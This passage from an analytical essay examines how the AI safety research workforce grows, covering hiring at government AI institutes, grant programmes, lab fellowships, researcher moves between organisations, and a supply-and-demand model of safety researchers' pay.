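The US institute is much smaller than AISI. It opened within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The New York Times put its funding for 2026 at about $10 million. AISI receives £66 million a year, or about $88 million. If each employee cost $250,000 a year including overheads, $10 million would pay for at most 40 people.

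Paul Christiano, the US AI Safety Institute's best-known early appointment, already worked in AI safety. Before becoming the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024, he had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI and co-founded the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit from which METR grew. He was also already on the British taskforce's advisory board. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had worked on economic policy at the White House. She left the institute in February 2025.

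The EU AI Office raises a different problem, relabelling. The European Commission set it up in 2024, partly to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and planned a staff of about 140. It built the office largely by reorganising an existing directorate into five units, only one of which was for AI safety. The others covered regulation, innovation policy, robotics and the use of AI for social good. An official who kept funding robotics research in the new office did not add to the number of people working on AI safety, but a lawyer reassigned from general digital policy to the rules for frontier models might have.

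Counting all 140 as AI safety staff would therefore overstate the office's contribution, perhaps severalfold. But 140 was a plan from 2024, and Christiano and Kelly are only two people, so this evidence doesn't show how many newcomers the two offices had hired, or how many staff they had lost, by late 2026.

### Grants as a second route

AISI also funds alignment research by people it does not employ. It launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. Irving (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, told an online forum for mathematicians that one aim was to get more experts in complexity theory, other areas of theory and software verification to work on safety, including people who had never done so. The call for applications, AISI's *The Alignment Project*, also invited researchers just beginning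 to explore the subject.

AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. These institutions outnumber the technical safety organisations in the 2025 headcount by about seven to one, so most applicants must have worked elsewhere. The figure is decent evidence that many academics will work on alignment if someone pays for it, but weaker evidence that they would change their research, because academics apply for many grants and are good at describing their current work in a funder's terms.

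AISI shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, about 7% of all those it received. The projects came from eight countries, according to Government Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join AI Alignment project*. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million. The grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged roughly £450,000.

AISI did not say in its announcement how many grantees were new to alignment, but the projects it described appear to involve a mix of newcomers and established researchers. LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop safer AI, was already in the field. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT appear to be changing direction, as they plan to apply the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems.

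A Stanford project by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli is harder to classify. It will test whether a training method that Silverstein had already helped develop can make models more predictable and easier to steer. Ganguli had received alignment funding before, as part of a $16.6 million round from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in April 2022, according to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. Three more Stanford professors, Ben Van Roy, Ramesh Johari and John Duchi, have grants to study how training can produce a dangerous model and what data would capture people's honest preferences, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. These are alignment questions, but someone would have to read the professors' earlier papers to tell whether the questions are new to them. The full list of awardees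 is public, so someone could check all 60 projects in a few days.

The postdoctoral researchers hired with a grant may be a bigger addition than the professors who win it. Most professors will go on teaching and running other projects, and might spend a day a week on the grant. At a British university, £450,000 would pay for about two postdocs for two years. A postdoc who would otherwise have worked on auction theory is a newcomer to AI safety, even if the announcement names only the professor.

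Applying to the fund can also lead to a new team. *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team*, by Draganov and Robertson, describes a group of eight in London that began with an application to the Alignment Project and a promise to hire researchers to work with AISI. Draganov, the team's research lead, was at LASR Labs, a safety training programme, when he helped with the application. If he was new to the field, his entry could be credited partly to the programme and partly to the new post.

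The fund's backers might have spent some of the £27 million on AI safety anyway. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and at least the last of these exists for that purpose. But existing funders would have struggled to support all 60 projects. When the fund launched, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had given about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. That was less than the fund's initial £15 million. Britain's research agency ARIA had a larger programme, at £59 million, but it was for a single project, Safeguarded AI.

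The applicants behind the 41 shortlisted proposals that AISI rejected would make a useful comparison group, because they also wanted to work on alignment and had passed the first round of review. The grants probably added few people if most of these applicants are publishing on alignment by 2028 without AISI's money, and many if most have returned to their old subjects while the grantees continue. The comparison would be imperfect, since reviewers presumably chose the stronger teams, but much better than counting grantees.

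How many newcomers stay will also depend on what they can apply for next. AISI had planned to open another round in summer 2026, but a similar programme that year is now unlikely, according to the fund's current page, AISI's *The Alignment Project*. AISI does expect to offer other academic grants. An economist whose alignment grant ends with no new one to follow it can easily go back to economics, and the field would then have gained two or three years of that person's work.

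## Where frontier labs and new nonprofits found their researchers

Frontier labs publish much less about their safety recruits than AISI did in 2023. A lab can fill a safety post with an engineer from one of its other teams, a specialist from a rival lab, someone from a nonprofit or government institute, or a fellow it has just trained. Of these, the engineers and fellows are the most likely to be new to AI safety.

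Superalignment, the OpenAI team that Leike co-led, grew and shrank largely by reassignment. OpenAI formed it in July 2023 from its existing alignment researchers and people from other parts of the company. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led it with Leike and made its work his main research focus. Sutskever and the others who came from different work added to the number of safety researchers without changing employer, but the existing alignment researchers were already in the field. In May 2024 OpenAI closed the team and folded its work into other research groups. Any members who went back to making models more capable then left AI safety, but nobody outside the company could have counted them.

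Labs have hired both researchers and managers from nonprofits. Fabien Roger moved to Anthropic from Redwood Research, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, joined Anthropic in 2025. Both already worked on AI safety, so neither move enlarged the field unless a newcomer took over their previous work.

### Fellows who stay

The Anthropic Fellows Program is the only lab route with useful published numbers. Anthropic planned to give a first cohort of 10 to 15 people six-month placements to support their first attempts at safety research. Placements now last four months. More than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, and over 35% of those in past cohorts went on to work full time on AI safety at Anthropic.

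Anthropic has also used a figure above 40% for two different measures. In an earlier version of its page, preserved in a copy titled *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*, the figure was the share of the first cohort who became employees. In a job advert for the May and July 2026 cohorts, it was the share of fellows who had received an offer. Rumage (2026), in *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, put the share with offers at 25% to 50%.

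If the first cohort was as small as planned, "more than 40%" could mean as few as five people. The current figure, 35%, would be 70 people if all 200 fellows had finished, and a little over 50 if a quarter of them were still on placements. In a 2025 count made from outside the company, McAleese found about 50 safety FTEs at Anthropic. The fellowship may therefore have supplied as many people in under two years as McAleese counted on the whole safety team.

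It is less clear how many of them were new to AI safety. Anthropic says successful fellows have come from physics, mathematics, computer science and cybersecurity, and it doesn't require a PhD, published papers or experience in machine learning. But it gives no breakdown, and at least two of the six fellows named in its advert had already done related research. Michael Hanna had published on interpretability as a doctoral student in Amsterdam, and Alex Cloud had co-written a safety paper through MATS. Cloud may have been new to the field when he joined MATS, in which case both programmes might count him as a newcomer.

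The advert also asks for people who are excited to move into full-time safety research and would be interested in a job at Anthropic. Some of them would have found a safety job without the fellowship, so the 35% measures how well Anthropic recruits, not how many people it adds to the field.

Anthropic spends roughly $360,000 on fellows for each one it hires, assuming it hires 35% of them and not counting the time its researchers spend mentoring. Each fellow receives a stipend of $3,850 a week, or about $65,000 over four months, plus about $60,000 for computing. The $360,000 figure overstates the cost of each person the field gains, because other fellows take safety jobs elsewhere and most publish research during the placement.

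The programme has also widened. Rumage lists separate streams for machine learning systems and reinforcement learning, alongside safety, security, and economics and policy. A fellow in one of the newer streams could spend four months making model training more efficient, so future totals for "Anthropic fellows" may include people who have never worked on safety.

### Moves between the labs

Many of the best-known moves since 2023 began at OpenAI. The company closed its Superalignment team and, in October 2024, its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for more capable AI. Six people who worked on safety or governance there went to the following places.

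| Person | Work at OpenAI | Next employer | Effect on the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Co-led Superalignment | Anthropic | Transfer |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-led Superalignment | Safe Superintelligence, which he co-founded | Depends on how one classifies the company |
| Collin Burns | Superalignment researcher | Anthropic | Transfer |
| John Schulman | Led alignment work after Leike left | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines Lab | Transfer, then probably an exit |
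| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | AI Futures Project, a nonprofit he founded | Transfer |
| Miles Brundage | Led AGI Readiness | AVERI, a nonprofit he founded to promote AI auditing | Transfer |

Four of the six clearly stayed in AI safety. Sutskever's company aims to build superintelligence safely but has no separate safety team that an outsider could count. Schulman moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to focus on alignment, but left about six months later for a new lab with broader aims.

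When a lab closes a team, it may not refill the posts. If Leike had left a team that carried on, OpenAI might have promoted others and hired someone new to the field, such as a physicist, for the junior post left open. His move would then have indirectly added a researcher. But a researcher who has just lost their team might leave the field, and a job offer from Anthropic could prevent that. I expect this was rare among the people in the table, since researchers with their records could easily have found other safety work.

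Moves from Google are harder to classify, because someone who chooses a lab for its reputation on safety may not be taking a safety job. Fortune (2025) suggested that Anthropic's commitment to safety had attracted some top engineers, and named Leike and the former Google researchers Niki Parmar and Neil Houlsby. Parmar and Houlsby were known for their work on model architectures and computer vision.

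Nicholas Carlini moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in 2025 and mentors its fellows. Before the move, he had spent years finding ways to attack machine learning models. He would count as a transfer if AI safety includes all research on robustness, but he might count as a newcomer if it includes only research on severe harm from advanced AI, even though much of his work stayed the same.

Some transfers temporarily reduce safety research. Google DeepMind reportedly enforces clauses that bar some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months, though Fortune did not report whether any safety staff were subject to them. If ten safety researchers waited out such clauses without working, the field would lose five to ten person-years. The clauses might also steer people towards nonprofits and governments, which are not obviously rivals.

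### The founding of Resolution

Resolution is a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Clark (2026) described it in *Import AI 461* as a joint venture by researchers from AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies mathematics to alignment. In its founding post, Resolution argued that the labs' experiments are unlikely to justify confidence in a superintelligent system before someone trains it. It plans to pursue several lines of theory and experiment at once and automate much of the work with AI. It hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time-equivalent staff by mid-2028.

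All seven founders of Resolution came from AISI or Timaeus. The best known is Geoffrey Irving, whose career shows how one person can appear in several employers' hiring figures. According to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*, he worked on computational physics and geometry at Pixar and other companies, then co-led a Google Brain project on proving theorems with neural networks. He joined OpenAI in 2017 and led its Reflection Team, and later led the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. He left DeepMind for AISI in December 2023 and moved to Resolution in 2026.

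If Irving's work at OpenAI was his first on AI safety, he entered the field once and then moved within it three times. In *Reflections on AISI*, he recalls spending a gap of about four months before he started at AISI on family travel, walks around London and some mathematics.

The other founders also had safety jobs already. Daniel Murfet had given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, so he was already working on alignment full time when he moved to Resolution. Alex Holness-Tofts had co-founded the training programme LASR and built an automated headhunting service at 80,000 Hours that made more than 50 placements in AI safety and governance, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. The remaining four were Jacob Pfau from AISI and Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi from Timaeus.

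#### The teams they left

Whether the founding enlarged the field depends first on what happened at AISI. AISI described its alignment team as new in a June 2025 job advertisement. A year later the team had lost Irving, Holness-Tofts and Pfau, and more of its researchers were due to follow them. Irving said he was leaving for family reasons, agreed to stay on as an adviser and invited experienced people to take over his job.

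Filling that job may take a while. Irving told 80,000 Hours that AISI found it much easier to hire talented junior people than senior researchers. But AISI could promote a senior researcher to Irving's post, give that person's job to a junior colleague, and hire a physicist from outside the field for the junior post. This vacancy chain would add one person to the field. If AISI left the top post empty or shrank the team, the chain would end before anyone new joined the field.

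The departures may also have affected people outside AISI. Holness-Tofts ran strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, which AISI is unlikely to repeat in 2026. There may be other reasons for this, such as AISI's change of leadership. But if the loss of staff contributed, an estimate of Resolution's effect should also count the academics who would have won grants in the next round.

Timaeus looks more like one half of a merger. In January 2026 it was advertising for research engineers, who would report to van Wingerden, and research scientists, who would report to Murfet. By June both managers were founders of Resolution, and other Timaeus researchers were going with them. When a whole group moves, its jobs generally move too, which leaves few vacancies for newcomers. A future headcount would need to avoid counting the same people under both Timaeus and Resolution.

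#### Who has joined since

Resolution's next group of named recruits were also experienced. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen announced a team of five: himself, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. They develop mathematical theories of how minds and agents work, in the tradition of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant used to work. The institute had given up technical research in 2024, so Resolution's jobs may have kept someone from leaving the field. But they had found ways to continue for two years, so it is hard to credit Resolution with keeping all five in the field.

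Resolution said in its founding post that a shortage of experienced researchers was already making it hard for funders to spend their money, and that its own recruitment might make the shortage worse. It did not plan to hire or train people who still needed substantial mentoring, and it worried that this might reduce their opportunities. Gillen's team intends to take interns and junior researchers, but only after recruiting more experienced ones.

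The best argument that the new jobs could add many researchers to the field is that Irving hopes to recruit mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists. He thinks strong theorists can make progress on alignment quickly even though it is new to them, partly because so few people have tried. Resolution is also building a philosophy team whose first hires will help set its agenda, according to Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*. A complexity theorist who leaves a university for one of these jobs is as new to the field as a graduate on a first fellowship, and will probably need less supervision.

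The founders and Gillen's team total 12 people, so Resolution will have to hire another 48 to reach 60, the middle of its target range. Those hires would add 24 people to the field if half were theorists and engineers who would otherwise have stayed out of it, but almost none if nearly all came from small alignment nonprofits that could not replace them.

Resolution's main funder could influence whether it adds researchers or moves existing ones. Coefficient Giving has granted it $160 million, of which $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Resolution does not explain how hiring success will be measured. If the target were simply a number of hires, a Berkeley alignment researcher would count the same as a string theorist, and Resolution could probably find the alignment researcher faster.

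### Organisations that began with less experienced people

Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, took part in the winter 2022/23 cohort of MATS under Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. In a testimonial published by MATS, he says that Apollo almost certainly would not have happened without the programme, because the founders needed to know and trust each other. At MATS they could see one another's research develop before committing.

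If Hobbhahn is right, MATS helped create an employer as well as training some researchers. But he had already published research on AI trends at Epoch AI, so he might well have worked on AI safety anyway. MATS also chose which testimonials to publish. So his account is better evidence that MATS brought the founders together than that it brought them into the field.

Apollo may now draw on different people and funding as it grows. In January 2026 it announced that it was leaving its charitable sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. It raised money from investors for a separate product team, whose first tools monitor AI coding agents (Apollo Research, 2026). An engineer from a software company might apply to that team without having considered a nonprofit. Catching dangerous behaviour by agents would count as AI safety work, but general improvements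 to the product might not, so Apollo's total staff will become a less reliable measure of its safety research.

Timaeus also started small. *Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) listed research and research training as the organisation's planned main activities. By 2026, Murfet had moved from pure mathematics to a full-time job at Timaeus, and two of its three original founders had gone on to help start Resolution.

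Irving recruited Beth Barnes to OpenAI, where she ran experiments on whether debates between people could help a judge reach the right answer. Her later move to found METR shifted an existing researcher rather than adding one, but most of METR's jobs would probably not have existed without it.

These histories suggest that transfers can increase as a field succeeds in training newcomers. People who were new in 2022 or 2023 had three or four years of experience by 2026, which made them obvious candidates to lead a new organisation. Some of Resolution's founders had been newcomers three years earlier, although looking only at the founding team would suggest a fixed pool of specialists.

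### People who leave for capabilities work

Some people trained in AI safety go on to do capabilities work, which means making AI systems more capable. The best data come from MATS's 2024 survey of its alumni. Three who had completed the programme before winter 2023–24 said they worked on capabilities. One was on the pretraining team at Anthropic, which carries out the first and largest stage of training a model. Another described their work there as both alignment and pretraining, and the third was at a startup incubator for safety-related companies. MATS originally listed five, but removed two who had not finished the programme before that winter.

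The published share was 1.4%, or one person, because two of the three answered too late to be counted. Including them would raise it to about 4%. In later career data from MATS, about eight alumni had safety jobs for every one with a capabilities job, so around 11% of the two groups combined worked on capabilities. The share may have risen as people changed jobs, or the survey may have missed some alumni working on capabilities. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyzes a later survey with 123 respondents and warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to take part.

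With eight safety researchers for every capabilities researcher, a funder who counted both as AI safety placements would overstate the number of safety researchers by an eighth. Sorting people by employer would not fix the count. Anthropic employs many safety researchers, but a MATS graduate on its pretraining team may work entirely on making Claude more capable.

Moves out of safety work within a lab are even harder to track, since neither team is likely to announce that an engineer has moved from interpretability to pretraining. Some people also return to safety work later, or split their time between safety and other work. MATS's data cover only people who went through one selective programme, so they are weak evidence about experienced lab staff, who may have more opportunities to leave safety work and larger financial reasons to do so.

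### Why famous names overstate transfers

News about the labs' hiring leans towards well-known people, as AISI's announcements did. Nearly all of these people are transfers, because becoming well known for AI safety takes years of work in the field. When Anthropic hires a former fellow who used to study physics, the only public trace may be a line on LinkedIn.

Suppose a lab hires 10 senior and 40 junior people for its safety team. Eight of the senior hires and eight of the junior hires come from other AI safety jobs, so transfers make up 16 of the 50, or 32%. If the press reports every senior hire and no junior ones, readers will think the figure is 80%.

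Anthropic's hiring shows the same pattern. The table of moves from OpenAI includes three people who went to Anthropic, and a longer list might include a dozen or two. The fellowship appears to have supplied 50 to 70. Even if half of those fellows had already worked on AI safety, Anthropic would have gained at least 25 people new to the field, most of whom no newspaper has mentioned.

Founding teams are similarly unrepresentative of an organization's later hires, because funders and recruits prefer founders with a record in the field. For example, METR's thirty-fifth employee is much more likely to be new to AI safety than its first.

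The bias is limited because junior transfers also go unreported. An engineer who leaves a small nonprofit for a lab after one year attracts no more attention than a physicist who joins from a university, and the nonprofit may struggle to replace the engineer. A lab could settle the question by publishing an anonymous table of what its last 50 safety hires were doing a year before they joined, including any fellowship, and how many of its safety staff had moved to other work in the meantime.

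## What pay says about how scarce researchers are

Employers rarely publish where their recruits came from, but many publish what they pay. If the supply of AI safety researchers is nearly fixed, new money for hiring will mostly raise salaries. If new jobs attract people from other work, the money will mostly increase the number of researchers.

A simple model of supply and demand shows how large the difference can be. Let s be the supply elasticity. Let e be its counterpart for employers, the demand elasticity, which is the percentage by which the number of people employers want falls when pay rises by one per cent. New funding raises the number of people employers want at the old pay by a share d. Pay then rises until the extra workers it attracts match the extra posts that employers still want to fill:

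s × rise in pay = d − e × rise in pay.

Solving this gives

rise in pay = d / (s + e)

rise in jobs = s × d / (s + e).

Suppose d is 30%, e is 0.5, and the field starts with 1,000 people who earn $200,000 each. The last column below divides the increase in the field's total wage bill by the number of researchers added.

| Supply elasticity | Rise in pay | Rise in jobs | Cost per added researcher |
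|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0% | No one added |
| 0.2 | 43% | 9% | $1.3 million |
| 2 | 12% | 24% | $320,000 |

The cost is so high at an elasticity of 0.2 because everyone already in the field gets the raise too. The wage bill grows by about $110 million, of which $86 million goes to the original 1,000 people. A funder that pays only for its own posts won't notice most of this increase, because other employers have to pay for it.

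In this model, dividing the rise in jobs by the rise in pay gives the supply elasticity only if nothing else changes the number of people who want the jobs. Suppose the elasticity is 0.2 and the release of ChatGPT makes 15% more people willing to work on safety at any given salary. Pay then rises by 21% and jobs by 19%, so dividing gives 0.9. Someone who took 0.9 as the elasticity would expect higher salaries to attract more than four times as many people as they really would.

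### How scientists have responded to money

The best-known evidence that scientists are in fixed supply comes from American defence spending. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, compared government spending on research and development (R&D) with the wages of scientists and engineers in a national survey. Federal R&D spending grew by 11% as a share of GDP between 1980 and 1984. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, reports Goolsbee's estimates that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, had no such raise, according to *Rerouting the pork barrel*, an article about the study. A general rise in engineers' pay therefore probably doesn't explain the increases.

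Goolsbee concluded that much of the government's R&D spending went into higher wages, and that the usual estimates of what R&D policy achieves might be 30% to 50% too high. Companies without government contracts also had to pay their scientists more, so the spending crowded out some private research.

These figures don't give a supply elasticity by themselves. If federal money had accounted for all the demand for physicists, d would have been about 11%, and the model with e at 0.5 would put s at about 1.3. If it had accounted for half, s would be about 0.4. A funder trying to estimate an elasticity from AI safety salaries has the same problem, because nobody knows exactly how much demand has grown.

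A later study, *The intellectual spoils of war?* (Van Reenen, Steinwender and Moretti, 2023), found more growth in research. It used changes in defence spending to isolate the effect of government money on industries in OECD countries and on firms in France. When government-funded R&D rose by 10%, privately funded R&D rose by 5% to 6%. According to an earlier version of the abstract, quoted in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*, the private increase reflected more R&D jobs and not just higher labour costs. Both studies could be right, because an industry can hire more researchers by taking them from other industries.

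Romer suggests that students might respond weakly to pay because they often don't know what it is. His research assistant asked 60 leading American graduate programmes in science and engineering what their graduates earned, and none supplied the figures, whereas seven of ten business schools included salary information with their application forms. Romer also found that supply from abroad was more flexible. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of American science and engineering doctorates awarded to US citizens rose by about a fifth, while the number awarded to foreigners doubled.

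*Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* (Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti, 2025) gives a more direct estimate, using patents from over seven million inventors across 132 research fields from 1970 to 2019. When the value of patents in a field rose by 1%, inventors put 0.14% more effort into that field. The increase was 0.17% up to 1995 and 0.07% afterwards, perhaps because researchers had become more specialised. Over ten-year periods, it ranged from 0.12% to 0.3%.

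An elasticity of 0.14 in the model above would mean that pay rose by 47% and jobs by only 7%. But Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues measured how the stock market responded to patents, not how much inventors were paid. If an inventor's pay rises by only 0.2% when a patent's value rises by 1%, the elasticity with respect to pay is 0.7. That happens to be close to a figure they cite from a survey of undergraduates, in which a 1% increase in expected earnings made a student 0.74% more likely to choose an occupation. Students can still change direction fairly easily, unlike most mid-career inventors.

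Established scientists seem especially reluctant to change subject. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied competitions in which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set money aside for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. Whether scientists applied depended far more on how similar the topic was to their earlier papers than on how much money was available. Being in the top percentile for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

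Each competition offered roughly $2 million to $3 million in total. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimated, from scientists' decisions about which competitions to enter, that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million to change their research by 30%. An earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), found that even a small change required four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

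Myers also compared winners with applicants whose proposals were equally good but had worse chances because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published more and did more of their work on the target topic, but both effects faded after four to five years.

NIH grants mostly pay for laboratories and staff, so Myers's estimates measure what scientists will do for research money, not for a higher salary. This makes them more useful for judging grants to academics, like those from AISI's Alignment Project, than for judging jobs. The Alignment Project attracted more than 800 applications with grants averaging about £450,000, far below $4 million. Theorists may be cheaper to redirect than biologists because they have no laboratory to re-equip. But Myers's result on similarity suggests that many applicants were already doing something close to alignment and would have to change little.

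#### Why AI safety may be different

AI safety had about 600 technical FTEs in 2025, when more than 300,000 people posted computer science preprints. Attracting 0.2% of those people would double the field's technical workforce. Physics in 1980 had no comparable pool of people who could do the work after a few months of training.

In the patent data, elasticities ranged from almost zero to 2.27 for electronic circuitry. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues suggest that supply is more elastic in fields that outsiders can learn quickly. Supply is probably also fairly elastic in much of AI safety, because a machine learning engineer who joins an evaluations team already knows most of the tools. It may be less elastic in theoretical alignment research. Safety employers also recruit internationally and often publish their salaries, so Romer's reasons for a weak response apply less.

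An elasticity of 0.14 therefore looks too low for AI safety as a whole over several years, but it could be about right for experienced alignment researchers over one year.

### What safety employers pay

AISI offered £85,000 to £135,000 for its technical posts in late 2023, according to The Stack's *Britain wants Talent*. The average civil servant in London earned about £39,000. AISI adds an allowance to the base salary so that it can pay more than civil service salary bands allow. The post leading work on AI model safeguards, for example, had a base of £54,710 and an allowance of £50,290 to £80,290. Staff receive the allowance as ordinary pay, but the employer's pension contribution, now 28.97%, applies only to the base, according to AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. On a base of £54,710, the contribution is worth about £16,000 a year.

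The New York Times reported that by May 2026, staff below the senior leaders could earn up to £145,000, or about $195,000. The US institute is part of the federal government, whose main pay scale has a similar maximum of just under $200,000.

METR has paid considerably more since its early days. Around the end of 2023, it advertised up to $365,000 for a research scientist, $420,000 for a research engineer and $555,000 for a technical team leader. In March 2026, its *Member of Technical Staff Research* ad listed a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, and potentially much more for exceptional people. By that summer, its *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* ad listed $286,000 to $503,000.

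| Employer and post | Date | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, technical posts | Late 2023 | £85,000–£135,000 |
| AISI, staff below senior leaders | May 2026 | Up to £145,000 |
| METR, research scientist | About the end of 2023 | $158,000–$365,000 |
| METR, research engineer | About the end of 2023 | $180,000–$420,000 |
| METR, technical team leader | About the end of 2023 | $209,000–$555,000 |
| METR, researcher or engineer | By April 2025 | $158,000–$276,000 |
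| METR, researcher | March 2026 | $250,000–$450,000 |
| METR, technical staff | Summer 2026 | $286,000–$503,000 |

Pay at the frontier labs is harder to compare. The Stack found that OpenAI and DeepMind adverts in late 2023 promised only "competitive" pay. METR describes its base salaries as competitive with the top labs, so the labs probably pay similar base salaries. The bigger difference is probably in company shares, which a nonprofit cannot offer. Many of AISI's staff gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies, according to The New York Times.

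How fast METR's pay has risen depends almost entirely on which old advert one starts from. The middle of the range in summer 2026 was $394,500. That is 51% above the middle of the range for the research scientist, 32% above the research engineer's, 3% above the team leader's, and 82% above the 2025 advert's. None of the old posts is an exact match, because METR has merged its applications for engineers, scientists and research leads into a single role, according to its *Member of Technical Staff*.

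The number of technical AI safety FTEs doubled between 2022 and 2025. If pay across technical AI safety rose by half over the same period, dividing the first increase by the second gives a supply elasticity of about 2. This is probably too high, because ChatGPT brought in people who would have come without a raise. One nonprofit's adverts are also a poor measure of pay in the whole field, and the formula is only approximate for changes this large.

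AISI's reported maximum pay rose by only 7% between late 2023 and May 2026, roughly in line with British consumer prices. Over a similar period, its technical staff grew from 23 to about 100. A single employer can grow at constant pay by hiring from others, as Romer points out about firms that receive research subsidies. The supply of researchers to the whole field is therefore less elastic than the supply to one employer.

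### Is it safety researchers who are scarce?

High salaries at METR may reflect a shortage of good AI engineers more than a shortage of safety specialists. Companies that do no safety research also pay heavily for AI skills. In November 2026, the AI startup Serval was trying to fill 100 engineering posts by offering recruits a $30,000 signing bonus and a $10,000 holiday, and offering $30,000 to any employee who referred a successful candidate, according to Main Street Independent's *Companies pay big bonuses and premiums to win AI-skilled workers* (2026). In 2025, Meta reportedly offered some top researchers packages worth up to $300 million.

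METR recruits from the same market. In an advert for a research scientist, it described the ideal candidate as a machine learning researcher with extensive experience of frontier language models. Its only firm requirement was a major role in at least one machine learning project. It counted experience in cybersecurity or at a frontier lab as a bonus, and did not ask for previous work on AI safety.

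Beth Barnes may therefore have meant people with these general skills when she told Business Insider that METR was short of people, not money. That shortage would be less of an obstacle to the field's growth than a shortage of safety specialists, because most people with these skills work outside AI safety.

People disagree about whether METR mostly adds researchers or moves existing ones. Someone who hires for METR wrote that only two or three of its staff at the time had worked full time on technical AI safety before joining, and that METR kept track of this to avoid taking people from other good work. A reader replied that about half the names on the staff list had been around the field for four to eight years, working on projects or looking for them. Both could be true if many of those people had been students, part-time researchers or governance staff.

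One could measure how scarce safety specialists are by comparing their pay with that of similar engineers who do other AI work. If safety salaries rose by 50% while the other engineers' salaries rose by 20%, safety employers would probably be competing for people with skills that few others have. If both rose by 50%, safety work would be no more attractive financially than before, and the rise would not show whether specialists were scarce.

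No one seems to have published such a comparison for matched jobs. An employer could gather partial evidence by recording where candidates go when they turn down an offer. If most go to other safety teams, a higher salary will mainly move researchers between teams, but if most go to product teams or trading firms, it could bring more people into the field.

### Too many junior applicants and too few senior ones

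The stipends at MATS suggest that pay did not limit the number of junior researchers, at least in 2023. Participants received $40 an hour that summer. For the winter of 2023–24, MATS and the charity that paid the stipends cut this to $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month. They had surveyed former participants, who would have accepted $2,160 a month on average. Over a third would have taken part for nothing, and the rest would have needed at least $3,486 a month on average.

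Cutting the stipend allowed MATS to admit about 18 more people for the same money. MATS still had 429 applicants for 63 places, and it heard of one person who would have applied if the stipend had been higher.

The survey probably understates how large a stipend applicants need. Anyone who found the stipend too low had not taken part in the programme, and participants already knew how useful it was. Some also had savings or a job to return to, and others took the free housing, office and food into account. One would have come without a stipend, but saw it as a sign that the programme was serious and meant for serious people.

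These applicants had a low supply elasticity, since a 25% cut in pay deterred few of them, but they were not scarce. In the model, pay adjusts until the number of willing people equals the number of posts, whereas MATS had far more willing people than places. When many suitable applicants are turned away, an employer who funds ten more places can fill them without raising pay, and a higher stipend would only attract more applicants. An elasticity estimate is therefore a poor guide to junior hiring unless we also know how many applicants meet the standard but get no offer.

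Irving found senior hiring much harder at AISI. It is closer to the version of the model with an elasticity of 0.2, because the number of people with ten years of experience can't grow quickly. Higher pay will mostly attract people who already have safety jobs.

Under the model, a 30% rise in demand for both groups would raise senior pay a lot and barely change junior pay. METR's adverts don't show this pattern: between its 2023 research scientist post and its summer 2026 range, the bottom of the advertised pay range rose by 81% and the top by 38%. METR may have stopped advertising for less experienced people, or the change may come from merging several roles. The Anthropic Fellows Program is another exception, with a stipend equivalent to about $200,000 a year, slightly more than AISI's reported maximum for experienced staff. Anthropic presumably pays this because the applicants it most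 wants could get well-paid work elsewhere, even though many others would come for less.

Today's shortage of senior staff may also ease. Freeman and Salzman describe a cycle in the market for engineers that arises because training takes years. A sudden rise in demand pushes up pay, which draws students into training, and pay can fall again when they all finish at about the same time. People who entered AI safety in 2023 will have seven years of experience in 2030. A funder who budgets for 2026 senior salaries indefinitely may be overestimating the cost, unless demand keeps growing as fast as supply.

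#### Mission and the market for young programmers

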